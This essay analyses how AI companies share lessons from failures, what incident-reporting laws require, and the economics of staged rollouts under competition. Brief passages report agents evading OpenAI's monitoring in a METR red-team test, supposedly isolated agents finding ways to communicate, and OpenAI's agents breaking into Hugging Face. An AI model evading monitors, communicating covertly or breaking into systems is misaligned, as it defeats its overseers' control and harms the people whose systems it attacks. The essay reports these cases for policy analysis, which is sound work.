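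American nuclear companies had good reasons to cooperate. Another meltdown could have closed every plant, and most companies had a local monopoly on electricity, so they lost little by helping one another. AI companies share the first reason, since a disaster at one could bring severe restrictions on all. But they compete for the same customers, and a description of how a model went wrong can reveal how its developer trained it.

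### What AI companies share

In late 2026, AI has something resembling most of these institutions, but nearly all of them depend on the companies' consent.

Voluntary post-mortems, such as OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update, provide the most detailed public lessons. A company usually writes one only after the public has noticed the failure, and chooses what to leave out. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm mostly from the press. It can show that a kind of accident has happened before, but journalists seldom have the logs that would explain why.

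The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to privately share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test models or improve safeguards. This restriction reduces the risk that a disclosure will help a rival's business.

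The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. By May 2026, the Forum was crediting the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. Outsiders can't verify those improvements because the Forum gave no figures or examples and, as a comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, the full agreement isn't public.

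The agreement is also narrow. The Forum limited it to a few severe risks so that the right specialists would receive information they could act on, which makes sense for biological weapons and cyberattacks. But most of the faults that AI companies have found through public use, including flattery, emotional dependence and sexual images of real people, seem to fall outside it. Developers that aren't members, such as xAI and Z.ai, also seem to fall outside it, although the Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

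In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, and some flattery in models from both companies. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more questions and made more mistakes. Testing by a rival is valuable because it can catch problems the developer misses. But both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to prevent a bad launch.

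METR comes closest to an accident investigator. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, it warned other developers that supposedly isolated agents could find ways to communicate. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test in which two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. When they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month. Other developers can read METR's account of the test and check whether their own reinforcement learning runs are monitored.

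Unlike the NTSB, METR needs a company's permission to investigate, and the company can limit what others learn. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since a faster race could itself be dangerous. But it means readers can't check METR's conclusion against the evidence METR examined.

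The proposed severity scale for jailbreaks could make private warnings easier to use, though it wouldn't require anyone to report what they find. At present, two companies may rate the same technique differently because they are judging different things. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unlock harmless tasks that the safeguards block as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. Under its proposal, the score would also determine how quickly a developer responds. In the most severe cases, the developer would start work on a remedy as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

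In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a more ambitious plan, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The authority would set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, support outside testing before release and accredit auditors. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says the companies planned to start it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They didn't expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would keep smaller competitors out.

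### What the law makes companies report

New laws make some reporting mandatory. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European Union's AI Act also requires reports from providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
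|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death after a model escapes control or someone steals or alters it, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by the office |
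| EU, AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing as a rule, since the reports are confidential |

Most of the failures that staged rollouts reveal would not meet the American triggers. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The GPT-4o update would not have qualified. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so it might not have qualified either, unless the agents' behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI. The European definition is broader and includes a single death that an AI system indirectly led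 to, so it could cover a suicide. But the company would first have to learn of the death and connect it with the chatbot.

The Forum's brief defends high thresholds on the grounds that if the law required a report of every anomaly, officials might overlook the serious ones, and companies might stop discussing small problems with one another for fear of creating a legal duty. It recommends leaving near misses to voluntary channels. The principle is sound, since aviation also keeps near misses separate from accidents. But NASA accepts reports from any pilot, controller or mechanic, protects them and publishes much of what it learns, whereas the Forum's channel is open only to companies that have signed its agreement.

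Deadlines involve a similar trade-off, since a company can report within 72 hours that something happened but may not yet know why. The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, and the EU's code deals with this by asking for a quick first notice and a fuller report later. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

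None of these laws requires anyone to send the report to the other companies that could learn from it. Those companies must rely on officials to pass the lesson on, and California's yearly summary has to be anonymous and aggregated. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still publish the full account, because thousands of pilots fly similar planes. But only a handful of companies make frontier models, so almost any useful detail would identify the one that reported. Officials could instead send a technical warning to all developers within days, as NASA does when a report reveals an urgent hazard.

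### Has one company's lesson changed another's practice?

In the best-documented success in AI, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic's own testers had missed. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, and its customers got the fix.

The case is less encouraging as a model for others. Amazon was a supplier to Anthropic, so it had more reason to help than an ordinary rival. The finding wasn't a published lesson, and the government took Fable offline before Anthropic had fixed the problem. Several competitors' models could do the same thing, but Anthropic didn't report that any competitor had changed its safeguards. The most recent example of a published method that spread is GPT-2's staged release, which at least two other groups imitated.

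Large software companies have repeated one another's failures even when the lesson was public. In August 2024, after an outage that made front pages around the world, CrowdStrike published its conclusion that data files should be released in stages. Engineers elsewhere almost certainly knew about it, yet Google Cloud and Cloudflare both had outages of the same kind in 2025. Cloudflare's engineers understood the lesson after their November outage, but they needed months to rebuild the systems that distributed the changes, and a second outage happened in December before they had finished.

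In 2022, Anthropic's researchers published a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. The next year, they published evidence that training models on people's preferences can encourage sycophancy, in a study that included models from OpenAI, a rival. OpenAI still added a launch test for it only after its own users had complained.

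## How slow should a rollout be when harms are found through use?

Delaying a product spares people any harm it would have done, but some harms come to light only when people use it. When steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). OpenAI also prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse when it released GPT-3.

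A rollout can therefore be too slow as well as too fast. Economists have begun to calculate the best pace for AI, and their answers range from several decades to an immediate full launch. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new product has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and nobody can tell beforehand. In each period that everyone uses it, society gains 1 if it is safe and loses 10 if it is unsafe. There are two periods, and the company can withdraw the product after the first.

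If the company launches to everyone, the first period is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average. By the end of that period, the company knows whether the product is safe. It withdraws the product if it is unsafe and otherwise keeps selling it, so the second period is worth 0.9 on average and the whole plan is worth 0.8.

The company could instead start with 1 percent of users. If this stage always shows whether the product is safe, the loss in the first period is only 0.001 and the plan is worth 0.899. But suppose the stage reveals an unsafe product only 30 percent of the time, and the company launches fully if it finds no problem. The second period is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.2, and the whole plan is worth 0.199.

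So far, we have assumed that withdrawing the product ends the harm. The last column shows the results if the harm continues after withdrawal, and everyone who used an unsafe product in the first period suffers the same amount again in the second.

| Plan | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Total | Total if harm continues after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full launch | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
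| 1% stage that always reveals the truth | 0.909 | 0.01 | 0.899 | 0.889 |
| 1% stage that reveals it 30% of the time | 0.909 | 0.71 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

A staged rollout is better than a full launch if the first stage is informative or the harm is irreversible. If withdrawing the product ends the harm, a first stage covering 1 percent of users has to catch about 90 percent of unsafe products to beat a full launch. Even a less informative stage is far better when the harm continues after withdrawal, because a full launch exposes everyone before anyone knows whether the product is safe.

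The weak stage also reassures the company running it more than it should. It finds nothing 97 percent of the time, but that result lowers the chance that the product is unsafe only from 10 percent to 7.2 percent.

The example's assumption that wide use reveals the truth within a period favours the full launch. Reports of delusions reached OpenAI more than two years after it opened ChatGPT to everyone. A full launch that revealed nothing in time would be worth −0.2, even if withdrawal could have ended the harm.

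### Does learning require use?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the case for going very slowly. It models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might not be able to remove chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm pupils' education. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, since people can do more harm by misusing a more capable AI.

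Each year without a disaster is a little good news. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is, then μ changes according to:

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In the numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming, μ, starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the yearly arrival rate, λ, is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent.

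If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement should slow adoption because it increases the damage in sectors that can't switch back. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less by comparison. When the possible damage is small, faster improvement should speed adoption instead. These figures are more illustration than forecast, because Acemoglu and Lensman had to assume how bad a disaster would be (one to five times a sector's output) and how many sectors would be stuck with the technology (half).

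Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. If the assumption holds, people can learn about a product without anyone using it, and waiting is the least harmful way to learn.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguishes "lab learning" from learning by doing, in which harms are found through use. In the second case, the chance of discovering a harm equals current use as a share of full use. Releasing to 1 percent of users gives a 1 percent chance, and only a full launch is certain to reveal whether the harm exists.

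This assumption overturns the case for waiting. If society can reverse its decision, the best policy is to adopt the technology fully or not at all, because a smaller stage reveals less about harms. In the two-period example, a 1 percent stage would miss 99 of every 100 unsafe products. A full launch afterwards would still be expected to do more harm than good, so the stage would achieve nothing. By comparison, an immediate full launch is worth 0.8.

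If the harm is irreversible, Gans finds that a partial first stage can be best, but it may have to be large. In the example, the best size under Gans's assumption is 45 percent of full use, because a smaller stage would reveal too little about the harm and a larger one would leave too many people with harm that can't be undone. Even at that size, the plan is worth only about 0.1.

Neither assumption suits every harm. Gans's underestimates how much a small stage can reveal when a harm is quick and easy to notice, since 1 percent of ChatGPT's users is 12 million people. It is more realistic for effects that depend on how many people use a product. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.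 Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption works best for harms that researchers can find in a laboratory, such as a model's ability to write cyberattacks.

The two sides disagree less about policy than in their models. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans also recommends small-scale experiments, because AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse.

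### Who should decide when a test is over?

Even a small, informative stage helps only if somebody acts on the result. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that can try its AI on a few users before releasing it to everyone. The developer bears only as much of the AI's harm as any one member of the public. It therefore skips tests that would benefit society and keeps selling some products that society would be better off without.

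Making the developer pay for all the harm would correct this, but a company can't pay more than it has. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore cap the payment at the developer's revenue. With the cap, the developer still withdraws a product once its harm is known, but it takes too many risks before then because others bear the worst losses. They propose combining liability with a compulsory test, which brings the developer's choices close to what is best for society.

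This result assumes that even a tiny test reveals the harm perfectly, as in the third row of the table. The only downside of testing is then the use that people miss in the meantime, which Guerreiro and colleagues consider small because a test usually takes up little of a product's life. That is reasonable for crashes, but if a harm takes a year to appear, an informative test could last longer than most AI models remain the newest of their line.

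In a new version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) changed the assumptions and the recommendation. They now assume that a larger test is more likely to be informative, with the first users adding the most to that chance, and that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. Liability then fails even without a cap, because a developer that expects no harm doesn't expect to pay for any. A tax on the expected harm could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should limit the size of the test and then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release.

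A test in this version either shows whether the product is safe or leaves everyone as uncertain as before. If it is inconclusive, the regulator keeps a risky product off the market. Suppose the weak stage in the example worked this way, giving a clear verdict 30 percent of the time, and the company launched only after a verdict of "safe". The plan would be worth 0.269 instead of 0.199, but 63 percent of the time it would keep a safe product from the public. An absence of complaints is not a clear verdict, but a physician's review of 500 prescriptions comes much closer to one.

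The regulator also has to judge the risk well. Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by society's beliefs, so their model can't show what happens if the developer's optimism is justified. In another paper, Gans finds that in many situations liability works better than restrictions set in advance. The disagreement is probably about whether developers foresee what they will have to pay.

Guerreiro and colleagues also disagree with Gans about releases that can't be undone. They treat such a release as a single decision, so the regulator either allows it or forbids it, and a test has no value. Gans assumes that only people who have already adopted the technology are stuck with it. His assumption is closer to a gradual rollout of a hosted chatbot, while theirs is closer to publishing a model's weights.

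Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of the testing they describe. The example is imperfect because the project's main purpose was to let trusted partners fix their software. All three models leave out competition between AI developers, which can make waiting hurt a company much more than it hurts society.

### The people who have to wait

The harm from delay is easy to overlook in a table of totals. Suppose the product in the two-period example is a medical treatment, each period is a year, and one unit stands for 1,000 lives. Compared with a full launch, the perfect 1 percent stage prevents 990 deaths from an unsafe treatment on average, but 891 people die whom a safe treatment would have saved. With the weak stage, the same 891 people die and only 290 deaths are prevented.

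Rolling out too fast and rolling out too slowly harm different people, and those harmed by delay are much harder to identify. A patient injured by a treatment can complain, sue or talk to a journalist. Someone who dies a year before a treatment arrives usually leaves no evidence that the delay mattered. Regulators and companies are therefore likely to hear more about harm from going too fast than from going too slowly.

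Furman (2024) argues in *How to Regulate AI Without Stifling Innovation* that regulators should count such losses, including additional cancer deaths if slower AI delays drug discovery, and should compare AI with the people who would otherwise do the work rather than with perfection. Both points are sound, but they don't settle how fast a rollout should be. Delaying a chatbot's new voice doesn't delay a cancer drug, and a company that cites future cures should be able to explain how the specific product would lead to them.

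The length of the delay matters as much as the number of people waiting. If a canary release produces results within an hour, users lose almost nothing by waiting, even if 99 percent of them have to. They lose much more by waiting a year, so a stage that long should have a good chance of revealing harms.

### Why medicine and entertainment need different speeds

Uses differ most obviously in how much harm an unsafe product could do. If the unsafe product in the example caused a loss of 2 instead of 10, a full launch would be worth 1.6 and the perfect 1 percent stage only 0.907. If the risk is 10 percent and the harm ends when the product is withdrawn, a perfect stage lasting a full period beats a full launch only when the possible loss is more than nine times the possible gain. An AI that prescribes medicine could meet that condition, but a film recommendation service rarely will.

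Medicine also suits small stages, which reveal a lot because one patient's reaction to a drug hardly depends on how many others take it, and doctors can examine each person. Gans points out that testing before release works well for drugs and other physical products, where test conditions resemble real use. Patients may have a great deal to lose by waiting, but they also have a great deal to lose from an irreversible mistake. Both risks together justify spending heavily on tests that are quick and thorough.

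Small tests are less reliable when the result depends on how people change their behaviour. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which may discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but could later give them more personal teaching. A short trial might lead a school to reject something useful. A social media algorithm could instead look harmless in a trial and change people's behaviour only after wide release.

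Some entertainment is unsafe to release quickly. A game whose main risk is crashing can go out to everyone soon after a canary release, since an update will fix it. A companion chatbot may also be entertainment, but its harm can take months to appear, and some users grieve when the company changes or withdraws it. People lose relatively little by waiting for a companion chatbot, so a larger trial with months of follow-up is easier to justify than for a treatment that patients urgently need.

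Without intervention, sectors may adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then adopt the technology early. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption in every sector without correcting the order. They suggest that governments could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This is harder with a general chatbot, which reaches every sector on the day it launches, so a government would have to restrict particular uses of it. Utah also regulated by use, but by permitting one, when it allowed an AI to prescribe only for acne.

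Society can also justify a faster rollout if it makes AI easier to give up. Gans recommends this in the same commentary, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *The right way to regulate AI*. A school that keeps some lessons and exams that work without chatbots can stop using chatbots if they harm learning. Gans also favours public funding for alternative AI designs, so that there is something to switch to if the dominant design proves harmful. Switching proved difficult in the nuclear industry, where military needs had shaped the early choice of reactors.

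## Where does competition cut staged rollouts short?

A company that waits for the results of a staged rollout may lose customers to one that doesn't. Two companies can therefore both hurry even though both would do better if they both waited.

Suppose two firms share a market worth 10, and each decides whether to release its new product in stages or all at once. If they make the same choice, each gets half the market. If only one releases all at once, it reaches customers sooner and gets 7, leaving 3 for the other. Releasing all at once also adds expected costs from harm, such as lawsuits and repairs.

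| What the firms do | If skipping costs the skipper 1 | If skipping costs the skipper 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stage | 5 each | 5 each |
| One skips | 6 for the skipper, 3 for the other | 4 for the skipper, 3 for the other |
| Both skip | 4 each | 2 each |

A firm gains 2 in sales by skipping a staged rollout, whatever its rival does. If skipping costs it only 1, both firms skip and get 4 each, though they would get 5 each if both staged. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If liability raises the cost to 3, both firms stage, unless they underestimate the risk and don't expect that cost.

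Firms that compete over repeated launches have another reason to stage them. If one firm skips staging today and its rival responds by skipping it from then on, the first firm gains 1 now and loses 1 at each later launch. Staging is then the better choice for any firm that values each launch at least half as much as the one before it. But the threat of retaliation works only if firms can see whether their rivals staged, and it fails if a single launch decides the competition.

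### Models of a race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI, which only one team can win. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

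Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds a risk of ε to the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

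| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and in this table so does having more teams. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also adds danger, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This is a reason not to advertise how capable an unreleased model is, but not a reason to withhold accident reports, which the race model leaves out.

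Later work casts doubt on the finding about information. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. According to the summary of their results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The two models probably give different results because teams in the older one choose only once and can't respond to each other over time.

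Another dispute is whether racing is always the best reply to a racing rival. Suppose a disaster would cost both firms in the example the same amount, H, whichever of them skipped staging. If the rival skips, a firm suffers H anyway, so it might as well skip too, however large H is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and predicts that both sides will deploy as if the risk did not exist. But if the rival stages and H is more than 2, a firm does better by staging too. It is then stable for both firms to stage or for both to skip, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

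*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma framing for related reasons. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A company that rushes and cites its rivals as the reason may therefore push them to rush too.

Customers can also punish a firm for rushing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a firm that ignores safety may be found out and lose its whole market. If a firm that skipped staging in the first example had more than a one-in-seven chance of losing its market this way, skipping would no longer pay against a rival that stages, even with the lower cost of harm.

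*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Unsafe development built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The results suggest that early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind can lead to unsafe development, as well as a taste for risk. But the participants faced no lawyers or regulators, so companies may be more cautious.

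### Less time for testing

The best-known reports of competition shortening safety work concern tests before launch. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that before the tests began it had invited staff to celebrate the launch. One employee involved said the tests were complete but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

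OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the launch, that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google. If so, OpenAI set the deadline because of competition, though it didn't give this as its reason.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. GPT-4 had been evaluated for about six months, and one person who tested it said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Days later, in a post about its new safety framework, OpenAI described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more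 frequent releases, alongside continued "deep dives" by experts.

Automation can reasonably make up for a shorter testing period when the tests involve sending a model many requests, since a computer can send thousands in an hour. It works less well for discoveries that depend on a person having a new idea. If such a discovery takes two months on average and could come at any time, testers have a 95 percent chance of making it within six months but only an 11 percent chance within a week. Extra time also does not help if nobody is testing for the fault, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

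### Bing and Bard

Competition affected the timing of two launches in February 2023 more openly. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race in search was starting that day, and told The Verge he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

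But both companies kept a limited first stage. Google gave Bard to trusted testers first and opened it to the public, through a waitlist, only on 21 March. The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop that launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Microsoft also had a waitlist, but people could move up it by making Microsoft's browser and search engine their defaults and installing the Bing app. This made the waitlist a way of taking customers from Google and filled the first stage with people who were unusually keen to get in.

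### Astra's impatient customers

A staged rollout can anger paying customers who have to wait, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September 2026, while only Daybreak organisations had the model, Pro subscribers flooded OpenAI's posts with complaints. They were used to getting new models on launch day, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Sam Altman apologised within hours for what he called a messy rollout, as TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports.

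OpenAI also offered to compensate paying users by resetting their usage limits for each day without Astra from 4 September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026). By 5 September, Altman had announced access for all paid plans in the parts of ChatGPT for long tasks and programming.

The complaints don't seem to have changed the schedule much, and may have sped up access by a day or two at most. Axios reported that OpenAI had promised on launch day, before the apology, that paying customers would get Astra "in the coming days". They got it within that time. Altman had said he hoped people could use the model over the weekend but couldn't guarantee it, and he announced the wider access as the weekend began.

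The complaints made it more expensive for OpenAI to keep to a schedule. A preview as long as GPT-5.6's would now mean giving every paying customer 13 resets, each of which lets people use more of the company's computing power. The complaints may be one reason GPT-6.2 went to subscribers on launch day in November, though it was also only an update.

Unhappy subscribers matter more to a company when they can switch to a competitor. Astra's price for developers matched Anthropic's Fable 5, and Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, called it clearly OpenAI's competitor to Fable. Constellation Research, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), judged that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals, and Semafor described the company as trying to regain the initiative. These are outsiders' interpretations, and OpenAI did not attribute the length of the short first stage it had announced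 to competition.

### Rivalry or ordinary impatience?

A company with no rivals would still hurry, because it earns nothing from a product it hasn't released. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* therefore separates a developer's reasons for racing into a preference for earlier rewards, the harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. Removing rivals would end only the contest, and liability would address the harm to others, but neither would make investors more patient.

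Launch dates alone are poor evidence of which reason mattered, because launches can fall close together by chance. If two companies each released a major model every ten weeks, paying no attention to each other, about one launch in five would fall within a week of a rival's. So the eight days between the launches of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026 are weak evidence of a race. An internal schedule that changed after a competitor's announcement would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish their schedules.

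### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Companies write about competition more openly in their safety policies than in their launch announcements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a "high" or "critical" level of dangerous ability. The second version, from April 2025, considers what OpenAI would do if another developer released such a model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but only if:

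- it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The last condition should stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it also ties the minimum to the least careful developer. If OpenAI blocked 99 percent of attacks and a rival blocked 60 percent, this condition would let OpenAI drop to 61 percent, letting through 39 times as many attacks. Open-weight models lower the minimum further because their developers can't enforce safeguards at all, and these models trail the best closed ones by only months.

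OpenAI's reasoning has some force, because a criminal who can download an equally capable model gains little by getting past ChatGPT's safeguards. But each company would judge only its own contribution to the risk. If ten developers in turn each raised the risk by 3 percent and considered that negligible, together they would raise it by 34 percent. Similarly, a series of slightly worse releases can each pass a canary test but add up to a large decline.

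The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. This is the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, although it concerns a promise about future models, not the length of a particular rollout.

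The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, in two situations:

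- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic promises to wait when it is well ahead or when everyone else is careful. In a close race with a careless rival, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The promise to wait when everyone else is careful makes sense if neither company gains by switching alone, whether both stage their rollouts or both skip the stages, because each then needs to know that the others will wait too. But developers still keep so much of what they learn secret that Anthropic may seldom have strong evidence about all its competitors.

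### When companies slow down anyway

Competition doesn't always cut staged rollouts short, and the best evidence is OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

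OpenAI delayed training as well as the launch. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted a large paused run on 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays" in research and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI accepted the costs and delays while at least one analyst thought it was falling behind.

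The framework required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards during the development of a critical model, so a written rule held when it was expensive to follow. But OpenAI had just been responsible for a public break-in, and a second one could have brought lawsuits and new laws, so in the terms of the example, its expected cost of skipping had gone up. We can't tell from its conduct that summer whether the rule would have been enough without the scandal. OpenAI has since said that it will revise the framework (also reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the clause about rivals may change too.

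A stage can also pay for itself, because companies can sell vetted access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their cybersecurity programmes. In the first example, a firm that earned more than 1 from its preview would do better to stage its release, whatever its rival did, even without liability. But the firm would then have a reason to choose its first users for what they will pay instead of what they might reveal.

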